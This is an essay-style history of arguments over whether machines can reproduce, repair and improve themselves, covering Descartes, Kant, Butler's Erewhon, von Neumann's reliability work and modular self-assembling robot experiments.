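# Self-Reproducing and Self-Improving Machines: The Arguments from the Nineteenth Century to Today

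## Machines, organisms and the powers in dispute

A self-reproducing machine is one that, in a suitable environment, produces another machine of its own kind. Living organisms reproduce, and philosophers, novelists, mathematicians and engineers have disagreed for more than three centuries over whether a machine could too. Their debate usually also concerns other abilities. Animals turn food into flesh, heal their wounds and pass small differences on to their young, and people design tools better than the ones they started with. Whether machines could come to resemble living things depends on which of these abilities are meant, and many contributors to the debate have not specified them.

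### Descartes's animals and Fontenelle's watches

The debate was first about animals. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes invited readers who knew of craftsmen's moving figures to see the living body as a machine too, made by God and incomparably better arranged. Gilby (2025), in *God's Machines*, traces part of this outlook to the intricate water-powered automata that Descartes came across at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris.

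Descartes, in his *Correspondence*, explained to the English philosopher Henry More in February 1649 why he thought animals were automata without thought. In humans, he argued, both the thinking mind and the mechanism of organs and nerves can move the body, and in a convulsion the mechanism moves it in spite of the mind. Everything that dogs and foxes do could come from the mechanism alone. Since people can already make automata that move without thought, he thought it reasonable that nature should make much finer ones, namely the animals. His main reason was that no animal has ever used speech to express a thought, as opposed to an impulse such as fear or hunger. He did not believe he had proved that animals lack thought, because nobody can see into an animal's heart. He still granted that animals have life, which he took to be the heat of the heart, and whatever sensation depends on a bodily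 organ.

On this doctrine, as *The use of scripture in the beast machine controversy* explains it, an animal's actions follow from the arrangement of its organs just as a watch's follow from the arrangement of its parts. The doctrine explained feeding better than reproduction. In the *Discourse*, Descartes gave a mechanical explanation of feeding. Blood rushing out from the heart leaves some of its particles in the limbs, where they displace others, and the pores of each part sort the particles as a sieve sorts grain. He had no such explanation for reproduction. He admitted that he did not yet know how nature produces an animal, and he supposed that God had formed the body whole. His later account of generation came out in 1664, after his death. *Animals and Machines*, a chapter in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's 2020 history of self-reproducing machines, judges it unsatisfying.

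Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle (1657–1757), a French writer who explained science to lay readers, pointed to this gap in a letter of 1683. He wrote that a dog-machine and a bitch-machine left together may in time produce a third little machine, whereas two watches can lie side by side all their lives without producing a third. Today in Science History's *Bernard le Bovier de Fontenelle Quotes*, which dates the letters to 1685, also quotes his conclusion, from a 1715 English translation, that things that are two and can make themselves three are "of a much higher Nature than a Machine".

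This argument does not prove that machines cannot reproduce. Watches do not breed, but no watchmaker had tried to make one that could, and the behavior of one kind of machine does not establish what all possible machines could do. The argument was still a good challenge, because anyone who called animals machines now had to explain how a machine could make another.

One response was to deny that the parents make anything. The theory of preformation, which was dominant until rival theories gradually weakened it in the eighteenth century, held that the foetus is at least partly formed before fertilisation (Storni 2022). Its extreme version, preexistence, held that the whole creature already exists and only has to grow. François Fénelon, a French archbishop who died in 1715, thought this solved nothing. In *Of Generation*, a chapter of his treatise on the existence of God, he granted for the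 sake of argument that animals are machines, but argued that people would admire a watchmaker more if his first two watches could stock the whole earth with watches. He thought that if parents contained moulds, each containing the moulds for every later generation, this would only require a more skilful maker. Fénelon also noted that parents do not know how their offspring are put together. Reproduction therefore does not require the parent to understand the design.

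In a more famous version of Fontenelle's joke, Queen Christina of Sweden tells Descartes that she has never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. The story is probably apocryphal. Taylor and Dorin searched the literature and wrote to historians who specialise in Descartes, the queen or early reproductive biology, most of whom had never heard it. The earliest version they found is in a 1924 Spanish text by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. The story is easy to believe because Christina did invite Descartes to Stockholm in 1649, and he accepted.

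### From absurdity to worry

Other writers pushed the comparison further than Descartes had. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes reversed it in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that if the heart is a spring and the joints are wheels, then a watch could also be said to have an artificial life. Julien Offray de La Mettrie extended Descartes's comparison to human beings in *Man a Machine* (1747). In 1769 the French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote a dialogue that compares the mind to a harpsichord with resonating strings. One speaker adds that if such an instrument could feel, feed itself and reproduce, it would live and give birth to little harpsichords, with or without a mate.

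Nobody in the dialogue explains how a harpsichord might reproduce. Diderot used the breeding harpsichord only as an illustration, to make it plausible that a feeling animal develops from a germ by material processes alone. Even so, *Animals and Machines* suggests that the dialogue may be the first work to defend the idea of a self-reproducing machine, which earlier works had dismissed as absurd. The public did not see the dialogue until 1830, so it had little chance to influence anyone before then.

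By then the steam engine had changed the kind of machine people saw around them. *Mechanical Transformations* (Halamek, 2021) describes Dorothy Wordsworth's reaction to a steam pump draining a mine, which she saw while touring Scotland in 1803 with her brother William and Samuel Taylor Coleridge. She felt that it had taken "the first step from brute matter to life and purpose". Some writers tried to calm such feelings. In 1831, after farm labourers had smashed threshing machines across England, the publisher Charles Knight assured the public that the new machinery differed from the wheel and the plough only in power and complexity. Halamek doubts that workers who had lost their livelihoods to the machines would have agreed.

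John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who had emigrated to the United States, is the first person known to have planned on machines multiplying, and he was delighted by the prospect. He published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men* in 1833. Taylor and Dorin recount in their *Afterword* (2024) that he proposed to end human labour with a few simple machines running on wind, waves, tides and sunlight. Only the first machines and moulds would cost anything, because those machines would make all the other machines and more moulds. In his financial projections, he assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year. He never built such machines, and the settlement he promoted in Venezuela in the 1840s ended with at least 23 of its members dead.

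The mood was different eleven years after Etzler's book, when Benjamin Disraeli, the future British prime minister, described industrial Manchester in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). The narrator asks why one should not say that a machine lives, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. The narrator finds the greatest mystery in machines making machines, which prompts "curious, and even awful, speculation". Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, connect the passage with wider unease about factory work and a growing sense that the new machinery could amplify itself.

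Disraeli's phrase, however, conflates machines that make other kinds of machine with machines that make more of their own kind. Manchester in 1844 had plenty of machines that cut and shaped parts for engines and looms, but people designed the products, assembled them and kept everything running, and none of the machines reproduced. Since Fontenelle's time, though, the tasks left to people had come to look like work that someone might one day mechanise.

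### Five separate powers

Five abilities of living things need separate names, because much of the later argument wrongly assumes that a machine with one such ability must be on the way to having all the others.

- *Assimilation* is taking material from the surroundings and making it part of the machine's own body. Burning coal does not count, because the coal never becomes part of the engine.
- *Self-repair* is detecting and correcting one's own damage without an outside repairer.
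- *Self-reproduction* is the production by a machine, in a suitable environment, of another machine of its kind. Some authors call this self-replication.
- *Inherited variation* is a difference in a machine, or in the stored plan of a machine, that passes to its offspring.
- *Redesign* is a deliberate change to a machine's plan, made by a machine in order to improve it. A random slip in copying is variation, even if it happens to help.

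Familiar objects can easily have one of these powers without the others. A crystal hanging in a strong enough solution draws dissolved material from the liquid and builds it into its own lattice. This is assimilation in the full sense, but the crystal has no plan that it could improve and no way to check for damage. Left alone, it mostly just gets bigger. If a knock breaks it, each piece can go on growing, but the knock caused the division.

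A candle flame is nearly the reverse. It can light a second candle, which can light a third, so flames multiply wherever there is wax and air. But the flame does not build the wax into a lasting body; the wax burns and drifts off as gas. A flame also inherits no traits from the flame that lit it. A flame lit from a match and one lit from a bonfire soon burn alike on the same wick, because the wick, wax and air determine what the flame is like.

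A mule eats, grows and heals, so it has the powers of assimilation and self-repair, but it almost never has young. If the ability to reproduce is what distinguishes organisms from machines, as on Fontenelle's view, then horses and donkeys are organisms but their offspring, the mule, is a machine. Nobody believes this, so reproduction cannot be the line between organisms and machines.

A lathe, which shapes metal by spinning it against a cutting tool, can make many of the parts for another lathe, but it has none of the five powers. The metal it cuts becomes part of the product, never part of the lathe itself. A mechanic repairs the lathe when it wears, someone else assembles the parts it makes, and engineers design the improved model. Cutting parts is one step among many in making a new lathe.

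The word "self" is also imprecise. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin point out that no system reproduces entirely by itself, since copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. A flame needs wax, for example, and a rabbit needs grass. How much help is too much is a matter of degree, but a photocopied page clearly gets too much, because it contributes only its pattern and the copier does the rest. Taylor and Dorin require the machines they discuss to collect and process their own raw materials before building the copy. Other authors accept a machine that assembles ready-made parts, so readers need to know which standard applies before they can judge a claim that someone has built a self-reproducing machine.

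### What Darwin added

Before 1859 the dispute was mostly about repair and reproduction, not improvement. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) wrote in 1790 that a watch neither makes other watches nor mends itself. William Paley (1743–1805), an English clergyman, imagined in 1802 a watch that does make other watches, and argued that it would still need a designer. Paley's watches are all alike, so they never get better however many generations there are, and the skill in the last watch must already have gone into the first.

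Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how useful traits could develop in organisms without anyone intending them. Offspring differ slightly from their parents and from one another, and some of these differences pass to the next generation. Organisms also produce more young than can survive. Those whose differences happen to suit their surroundings leave more descendants, so useful differences become common and accumulate over many generations. If machines could reproduce with inherited variation, and if some variants did better than others, the same reasoning would apply to them, and their remote descendants might do things that no engineer had planned.

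The American botanist Asa Gray came close to saying so within a year. Reviewing Darwin in July 1860, he compared evolution to the history of boats, in which people try a new rig or rudder, keep what works and let the rest go out of use, until one primitive boat has given rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. He wrote that "if boats could engender," their variations would pass down as those of cattle do. In Gray's picture, though, people do both the varying and the choosing, and Taylor and Dorin doubt in another chapter, *Babbage Meets Darwin*, that he had self-reproducing technology in mind. Combining evolution with self-reproducing machines was less obvious then than it looks now. Darwin's grandfather Erasmus had written on evolution and designed a copying device for handwriting and a mechanical bird, but Taylor and Dorin found no sign that he ever put the ideas together.

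Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, began arguing in 1863 that machines already reproduce with human help. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall (1842–1924), later a founder of neoclassical economics, described to a Cambridge discussion club a learning machine that might make others like itself, each slightly different. A character in the last book by the novelist George Eliot (1819–1880), published in 1879, foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves without being conscious. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) moved the subject from speculation to theory in the late 1940s and early 1950s by working out how a machine could build another as complex as itself.

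### Copying, evolving and manufacturing

Taylor and Dorin sort the machines in this literature by what their inventors wanted from them. A *standard-replicator*, such as Paley's watch, only makes faithful copies of itself. An *evo-replicator* also passes on variations, so that natural selection can act on its descendants, as Marshall imagined. A *maker-replicator* makes other goods besides copies of itself, as Etzler's machines would have done. Its appeal is economic, because someone pays for the first machine and sends it to a desert or an asteroid, where it builds the rest of the workforce. Reliability also matters less, because a machine that cannot repair itself can still make a replacement before it breaks down.

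These categories do not exactly match the five powers. Making other goods is not one of the five, and a machine could do it very well without having any of them. Redesign has no category of its own in Taylor and Dorin's scheme, although a machine that deliberately improved its successors would change much faster than one that relied on chance improvements.

The categories show a conflict of aims. People who work on evo-replicators hope their machines will acquire abilities that no designer gave them. This is generally the main thing that people who work on maker-replicators want to prevent, since a factory that evolves may stop making what its owners ordered. Von Neumann's design fits both categories because it could manufacture a wide range of products and could also evolve.

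## Taking in material and repairing damage

### Kant's watch

Kant's remark that a watch neither makes other watches nor mends itself belongs to a longer argument about organisms. Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), wanted to know when people must think of a natural thing as organised for its own sake, and not only as useful to something else, as grass is useful to an ox. He concluded that the parts of such a thing must produce one another. In section 65 he used the watch as an example of an object whose parts do not. His argument has six steps:

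1. One part of a watch moves the others, but no part produces the others.
2. The cause of the parts and of their form lies outside the watch, in a maker who worked from an idea of the whole.
3. A watch therefore does not make other watches out of foreign material. Nor does it replace parts it has lost, make up for defects in its original construction or repair itself when it goes wrong.
4. We can expect all of these things from organisms.
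5. A machine has only *moving power*. An organism also has *formative power*, which it passes on to materials that did not have it before.
6. An organism is therefore "not a mere machine".

Kant's claim about wheels is true of watches but not of machines in general. A machinist can use a lathe to cut a new screw for the same lathe, so that some parts of the machine help to produce another. The machinist still does much of the work, such as measuring the old screw and fitting the new one.

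The point about the outside maker applies much more widely, since people designed and built the first machine of every kind. But we can infer very little about what a machine can do from where it came from. An engineer could build a machine that carries spare wheels and fits them when the old ones wear out. That machine would have an outside maker, as a watch does, and would still replace its own parts.

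Kant's claim that machines have only moving power is also about all machines, but his only example in section 65 is the watch. If he meant the claim as a definition, a device that repaired itself would not count as a "mere machine", and the argument would set no limit on what engineers could build. If he meant it as a generalisation, the watch is not enough to establish it, and any self-repairing machine would refute it.

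The difference between forming a thing and moving its material into place is also unclear. A lathe forms a screw by moving a cutter along a turning rod. Kant could reply that the person at the lathe has the plan of the screw in mind, whereas a tree needs nobody to plan its leaves. On that reading, the disagreement is about whether a machine could contain and follow a plan of its own parts.

Kant did not claim to have proved that mechanical causes cannot produce organisms. He held that the idea of a natural purpose guides the study of living things but does not explain how they arise. He encouraged naturalists to push mechanical explanation as far as they could, although he was sure that humans would never complete it. His watch example therefore describes what clockwork lacked in 1790 and does not settle what later machines might do.

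### Food and fuel

In section 64 of the Critique of Judgment, Kant used a tree to describe assimilation. The tree turns the matter it absorbs into a substance that nothing outside the tree supplies, then uses that substance to grow. He thought human skill was infinitely far from rebuilding such plant products from their elements. Nobody has built a tree, but chemists have since made many plant substances from simpler ingredients, including indigo and vanillin.

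The tree both processes raw material and builds it into itself. A machine could skip the processing by finding finished parts and attaching them to itself. That would still be assimilation, but a much easier kind, because a factory elsewhere would have done the processing.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a treatise by a fictional author who argues that machines have recently begun to feed. In the chapter *The Machines*, he says that a plough or a spade has to eat through the stomach of a man or a horse, but that many newer machines have "stomachs of their own". When others object that machines have no reproductive system, he answers that until recently they had no "germs of a mouth and stomach" either, so reproduction may follow.

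Butler's fictional author was right that the furnace was an important change, because an engine with its own furnace does not depend on muscles for its power. But the furnace does only part of what a stomach does, since it supplies energy but no material for growth or repair. The coal leaves as gas and ash, so after a year's work the engine consists of the same iron as before, less whatever has worn away. The main material it gains is limescale from hard water, which someone has to chip out of the boiler.

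The treatise even includes evidence of this difference. Butler's author quotes a scientist's energy accounts for an animal, which balance the food it eats against the work it does, the heat it gives off, and the heat that would come from burning the matter its body has shed and, after death, the body itself. The accounts need the entries for shed matter and the body because some of the food has become body. A steam engine's accounts would not need them, because none of the coal has become engine. Butler's author quotes the passage to show that people cannot create energy any more than machines can, and he does not comment on the entries for the body.

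Fuel alone cannot repair a machine. Unlike an animal, which uses food to heal a cut, a steam engine cannot use coal to thicken a boiler wall that is wearing thin. The machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair" that George Eliot's character imagined would have needed to take in material for their bodies as well as fuel.

### Repairing the repairer

Self-repair needs more than material. It also needs equipment for finding and correcting damage, and that equipment can break too.

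E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a machine whose repair system breaks down. People live in underground rooms, where a single worldwide Machine feeds, clothes and houses them and a Mending Apparatus keeps it in order. The first faults are small ones, such as gasping noises in the music, mouldy artificial fruit and bathwater that stinks. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises repairs but doesn't make them, and they get used to the faults. Then beds all over the world fail to appear, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. By this time nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole. Communication fails next, then the light and the air, and the inhabitants die.

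The story suggests a general argument against self-repair. A machine that wears out needs a mender. The mender wears out too, so it needs its own mender, and so on without end. Unless a person does the repairs at some point in this chain, all the machines eventually stop.

This argument assumes that each mender needs another mender that is not already in the series. But two machines that can mend each other do not need a third. Repair fails only if both are broken at the same time, and engineers have long known how to calculate how often that happens.

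Suppose that each machine fails on average once every 100 days, and that its partner takes one day on average to mend it. Li (2016), in *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate & Repair Rate*, derives the average time until both are down for the first time:

(3λ + μ) / (2λ²)

Here λ is each machine's failure rate and μ is the repair rate. With λ = 0.01 per day and μ = 1 per day, the formula gives 1.03 / 0.0002 = 5,150 days, or about 14 years.

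A rougher calculation shows where the number comes from. While both machines are running, one fails every 50 days on average. The average repair takes a hundredth of a machine's average running time before it fails, so the second machine fails before the first is repaired only once in 101 times. So it takes an average of 101 rounds of running and repair before both machines are down. Each round lasts just under 51 days on average, and 101 rounds make 5,150 days.

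Two machines that cannot repair each other last an average of 3/(2λ), or 150 days, until both have failed, compared with 100 days for one machine. Mutual repair adds the other 5,000 days. A third machine on the same terms, with only one repair at a time, raises the average to about 173,500 days, or 475 years.

These figures depend on assumptions that often don't hold for real machines. The formula treats a machine as equally likely to fail on any day of its life, so it ignores ageing. It also treats failures as independent, but a flood or a shared design flaw could stop both machines at once. Extra partners don't help if they all need the same missing part.

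Undetected faults are another problem. Li gives the example of two cooling fans, where the second can take over only if the system detects that the first has failed. Suppose the partner fails to detect one fault in a hundred and then runs alone until it fails too. The average time until both are down drops from 5,150 days to 2,625. Forster's Machine goes wrong in a similar way at first, because people report the faults and then learn to live with them.

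So the regress argument does not rule out self-repair, and a few machines that check and repair each other could run for a very long time. But the argument is partly right, because for any fixed number of such machines, the average time until all of them are down at once is finite, and after that none is left to start the repairs.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Repair takes time, and a faulty part can spoil a machine's work in the meantime. Von Neumann (1952) took up this problem in a series of Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He wanted to know how a machine could give correct results while some of its parts were making errors.

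He started with a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a machine do the same calculation, each is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. A perfect voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give, so the result is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of this is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 that is 0.000298, or about 0.03%, so the vote is wrong about 34 times less often than a single copy.

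A real voter is also made of parts and can make errors. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, the overall chance of error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If the voter is wrong 0.1% of the time, the result is wrong about 0.13% of the time. If the voter is wrong 1% of the time, as each copy is, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time, which is slightly worse than using one copy and no vote. This is Forster's problem again. The American mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, compared it to the old question of who will watch the watchman. Shannon (1958) explained in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that taking a vote on the votes does not solve the problem, because unreliable parts have to count those votes too.

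Voting is still useful in a long calculation, because it stops errors from accumulating. If a signal passes through 160 parts in a row, and each part reverses it by mistake 0.41% of the time, the final signal is wrong about 37% of the time. Von Neumann showed how to build votes into every stage of a network so that, with parts of this quality, each final output is wrong at most 2% of the time, however long the calculation is. His construction needs parts that err less than 0.73% of the time. More elaborate voting could raise that limit, but not beyond one error in six, because at that rate repeated voting makes the results drift towards being wrong half the time, when they carry no information.

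Each extra stage roughly triples the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many. He noted that this was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

His second method, *multiplexing*, needs far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands of wires and each part with a large set of parts working in parallel. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are active and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, another set of parts takes small majority votes among wires drawn from all over the bundle, which corrects most of the stray wires before errors build up. Because no single vote decides the result, the machine as a whole can be far more reliable than any of its parts.

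Von Neumann worked out an example for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, using parts that err 0.5% of the time, the computer would need a bundle of 14,000 wires in place of each wire and 42,000 parts in place of each part. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable. He thought this much duplication was impractical with the technology of 1952 but not unreasonable for nerve cells, which are small and very numerous.

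Both methods hide errors without repairing the parts that cause them. Von Neumann assumed that each part errs at a constant rate regardless of its history, which he admitted was unrealistic. If parts break and stay broken, the working parts eventually stop being a majority. Voting can still help with repair, because a copy that keeps disagreeing with the other two is probably faulty. A vote can therefore reveal the hidden faults that do so much harm to machines that repair each other.

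### Robots that take in parts

All these calculations leave out the physical work of replacing a bad part, which a group at Columbia University has tried with real robots. The group's leader, the engineer Hod Lipson, argues in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* that as robots take on more work, people will not be able to look after them all, so robots must learn to look after themselves.

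In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a process to count as robot metabolism. The robot may get physical help to grow only from other robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy, robots and robot parts from outside. Their robots consist of identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end lets it join other bars at a wide range of angles, and it detaches by pulling the magnet back inside its shell.

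In the growth experiment, six separate links crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

Folding was the hard part. Over 37 attempts, the team adjusted the obstacle and the carpet while the human operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the links formed their first tetrahedron on the sixth try. The team also ran 2,000 computer simulations of 20 minutes each in which the links received random commands. The links formed the flat diamond in 44.3% of the runs but never formed a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues conclude that links acting at random could still grow given enough time. That may well be true, but the simulations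 don't show how long it would take.

The walking stick raised the tetrahedron's speed down a 10° slope by 66.5%, from roughly 11 to 18 centimetres a minute. The gain from this added material came from quicker steps. The robot covered less ground per step with the stick, but each step took 16 seconds instead of 36. Its speed also varied much more, because it tended to turn away from the direction of the slope. The measurements exclude stretches in which a robot got stuck or crawled out of the test area.

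The team tested two kinds of repair. First, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart at the magnets and tried to get back into shape. Each of the three shapes tested re-formed at least once, but several attempts failed, some because links rolled away down the slope. The team kept the drop low to avoid breaking the links themselves.

The second test was closer to replacing a worn-out organ. A link shuts down and lets go when its battery runs low. The team triggered this shutdown in the walking stick of a robot that had already attached itself to a spare link. The old stick fell off and rolled away. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare after a little over three minutes and was walking with it about three minutes later. The paper describes one successful replacement and gives no success rate.

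This is only partly self-repair. The link can detect one kind of fault in itself, a low battery, but a person steered the robot to the spare and through the exchange. The method would not work for many other faults. For example, a link with a jammed motor could not pull back its magnets to let go.

In the last experiment, one robot helped to form another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a slotted platform, reached down through the slot and lifted a flat arrangement of links so that they could join up underneath. The new tetrahedron then crawled away. The team spent 61 trials working out a suitable arrangement, and after the last change, three of ten attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused many of the failures.

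In all these experiments, people supplied each link complete with motors, magnets, a small computer, a radio and charged batteries. The materials for each link cost more than $200. People also built the slopes, the ledge and the slotted platform, and an operator at a keyboard chose the robots' moves or started prepared sequences of them. The robots did assimilate material, because the added links became working parts of their bodies. But they could use only finished links, so they did none of the processing that Kant described in the tree.

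### When replacement becomes reproduction

A seven-link robot that can shed one link and pick up a new one could in principle repeat this until it has replaced all seven. Philosophers have long debated whether an object whose parts have all been replaced is still the same object. Either way, there is one robot at the start and one at the end, so the robot has not reproduced.

Suppose the seven discarded links still work and are joined into a second robot. Whether the first robot has reproduced depends on who joined them. If the first robot did, it has reproduced, regardless of which robot contains the original links. If a technician did, the first robot has only renewed itself, and the technician has built another. A robot can also reproduce without giving up any parts. In *Robotic Budding* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a robot that keeps all its own modules while an operator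 steers it to assemble spare ones into a second robot.

A machine that can replace every one of its parts may still be unable to reproduce. While it replaces a part, the rest of its body holds everything else in place, but a new machine has to hold together while it is still unfinished. A finished tetrahedron of Truss Links could pick up a seventh link, but forming the tetrahedron took a ledge, an obstacle and many failed attempts. In the slotted-platform trials, an existing robot provided the missing support by holding up the unfinished one.

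Kant made a similar distinction. He regarded a tree's growth as a kind of generation, but listed it separately from the tree's production of another tree. The distinction matters in practice for machines that repair each other. A fixed number of such machines will eventually all be broken at the same time, however well they repair each other. But if they can also build new machines faster than they lose old ones, the group may last indefinitely.

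## Samuel Butler's argument that machines already reproduce

A group of machines could build new machines even if no machine in the group could copy itself on its own. Samuel Butler argued that the machines of his day already formed such a group, provided the people who worked with them counted as part of it. He developed the idea in three texts between 1863 and 1872.

### From sheep to machines

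After Cambridge, Butler decided that he could not in good conscience become a clergyman like his father. He wanted to study art, but his father disapproved, so in October 1859 he sailed for New Zealand. By late 1860 he had a sheep run about 90 miles from Christchurch. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he spent much of his time in the town and wrote for its newspaper, *The Press*.

Darwin's *Origin* reached Butler soon after he arrived in New Zealand. In December 1862 he defended it in an anonymous dialogue in *The Press*, later reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his journalism. Some of his examples came from farming: 500 ewes soon become 5,000 if nothing checks them, and careful culling improves a flock. A copy reached Darwin, who did not know who wrote it. He sent it to a magazine editor, hoping it would be reprinted, and praised it for giving "so clear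 and accurate a view" of his theory.

Darwin had traced living things back to one or a few simple ancestors, and Butler wanted to know where those ancestors had come from. *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development* (Kerrigan, 2011) quotes Butler's 1880 account of what he thought next. A clockwork mouse can fool a cat, he reasoned, and a better one that seemed to eat and wash its face might fool a person for a while. Perhaps living things are only mechanisms too complicated for anyone to understand. If so, a complicated enough machine would be as alive as anything else, and people were already doing their best to make machines more complicated.

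*The Press* printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, over the signature "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals, and that they all descended from the lever. As an example of a vestigial organ, he gave the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which he said was the remnant of a flat base that had once kept the hot bowl off the table. He predicted that people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and that machines would treat them well because they needed them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

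The letter is inconsistent about reproduction. Butler first wrote that helping machines to give birth would "remain always in our hands". A few lines later he suggested that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. He noticed that machinery was already "begetting machinery", but held that machines would depend entirely on people to continue their species until those organs developed.

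Butler returned to England in 1864 and expanded the letter into "The Mechanical Creation", which a London paper, *The Reasoner*, published on 1 July 1865. The full argument came in *Erewhon*, whose narrator visits a country that has destroyed the inventions of the preceding 271 years. He translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to destroy them. Its fictional author treats human help as part of how machines reproduce, whereas Butler had earlier treated it as a sign that they could not yet do so.

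### The argument and its definition

The passage on reproduction is in chapter 24 of the edition that Standard Ebooks publishes. Its core has three steps:

1. A reproductive system is a system for reproduction, that is, whatever systematically produces new members of a class.
2. Machines systematically produce nearly all machines.
3. Therefore machines have a reproductive system.

The definition in the first step is too broad. Bakeries systematically produce new loaves, so on this definition loaves have a reproductive system. Butler could exclude loaves by requiring that existing members of the class help to produce the new ones. Machines would pass this test, but so would hammers, since smiths have used hammers to make hammers for thousands of years. Anyone who denies that hammers reproduce needs a stricter test, and each objection that Butler's author considers suggests one.

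Butler quickly answers the objection that machines cannot mate. He grants that nobody is likely to see two steam engines with their young playing outside the shed. But plants and animals already reproduce in very different ways, so a new class of living things might have yet another. This reply is sound, because many organisms reproduce without mating.

### The bee and the engineer

A more serious objection is that machines produce machines only because people make them do it. Butler's author replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

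The clover does show that a living thing can need outside help to reproduce. Farmers' red clover in Butler's own province produced very little seed until settlers introduced bumblebees from England in 1885, but it was no less a living plant before the bees arrived.

The analogy fails because bees and engineers give different kinds of help. A bee carries pollen from one flower to another, but the plan of the new plant is in the pollen and the egg cell it fertilises. A gardener with a paintbrush could do the bee's job without knowing how clover grows. Nobody could build a steam engine without knowing its plan, which is in the engineer's head and drawings.

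We can find out where a plan is stored by changing something and seeing whether the next generation changes too. If a clover plant has unusually pale flowers for hereditary reasons, its seedlings will tend to have them too, whichever bee pollinates it. But if a factory's steam engine has an unusually long piston, the engines built there will not have one, because the workers follow the drawing. If the engineer alters the drawing, the next engine will be different even though the old one has not changed.

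There are exceptions. A lathe with an uneven guide screw cuts uneven screws, and if one of these is used as the guide screw in another lathe, the fault passes from machine to machine. But this is a fault in carrying out the plan, and a careful engineer will measure the screw and correct the fault.

A steam engine does much of the work of making new steam engines, whereas a page being photocopied does none of the work and only supplies the pattern. The engine supplies a pattern only if a rival manufacturer takes it apart to copy it.

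Butler's author gives another example of outside help, the "minute animalcules" (sperm) from which each person springs. He says they are quite distinct from us and act without caring what we think, yet are part of our reproductive system. But a parent's body makes the sperm, and each sperm carries half of a plan, so it corresponds to the clover's pollen rather than to the bee.

Butler could reply that if people belong to the machines' reproductive system, then their drawings do too, so the system does contain the plan. This is consistent, but it changes the conclusion to say that people and machines reproduce together, and no critic had denied that people can use machines to make more machines. By the same reasoning, machines would be part of the human reproductive system. Butler's author comes close to accepting this when he estimates that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost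 all machines and the knowledge to make new ones.

### Thimbles, eggs and ants

Another objection is that machines do not produce their own kind. A machine can make a thimble, but a thimble never makes another thimble. Butler's author replies that very few creatures produce their own kind directly. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, and only then a butterfly.

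This shows that offspring need not look like their parents at first. But the egg eventually grows into a butterfly, given warmth and leaves, while a thimble never grows into a machine for making thimbles. The butterfly's cycle returns to its start, and the critic's point was that the machines' cycle never does. Butler's author partly admits this, since he grants that machines so far have only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

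His comparison with ants is better. Most ants never breed, but gather food and do other work while a few reproduce for the whole colony. Certain classes of machine might likewise be fertile while the rest do other jobs. Butler had already suggested something similar in 1865, in a passage that Kerrigan quotes. He wrote that steam engines, like the angels in heaven, do not marry, but that their part in making machinery hints at a "vicarious arrangement" for reproduction.

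If Butler was right, machines can count as reproducing even though thimbles don't make thimbles, just as ants reproduce even though worker ants are barren. But some machines would have to produce the others, as a queen ant produces the workers. The best candidates are machine tools such as lathes, drills and planers, which cut parts for looms, thimble presses and more machine tools.

A queen ant's eggs can develop into workers or new queens, so the colony's line continues through her. Machine tools would be comparable to her only if they produced complete machine tools, but in 1872 they produced parts that skilled workers filed to fit, assembled and tested. Butler's comparison with ants is still a good answer to the critic, because a class of machines could reproduce even if most of its members were sterile, but it does not provide an example of a fertile machine.

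### The engine as a city

Butler's author also answers the objection that no steam engine had ever been made entirely by another steam engine, or by two. He thinks this mistakes a complicated machine for a single thing, when it is really "a city or society". Each part of an engine has special breeders that make only that part, and another department of the same system puts the parts together. He says we miss this because our own bodies grow from a single centre and we expect everything else to do the same.

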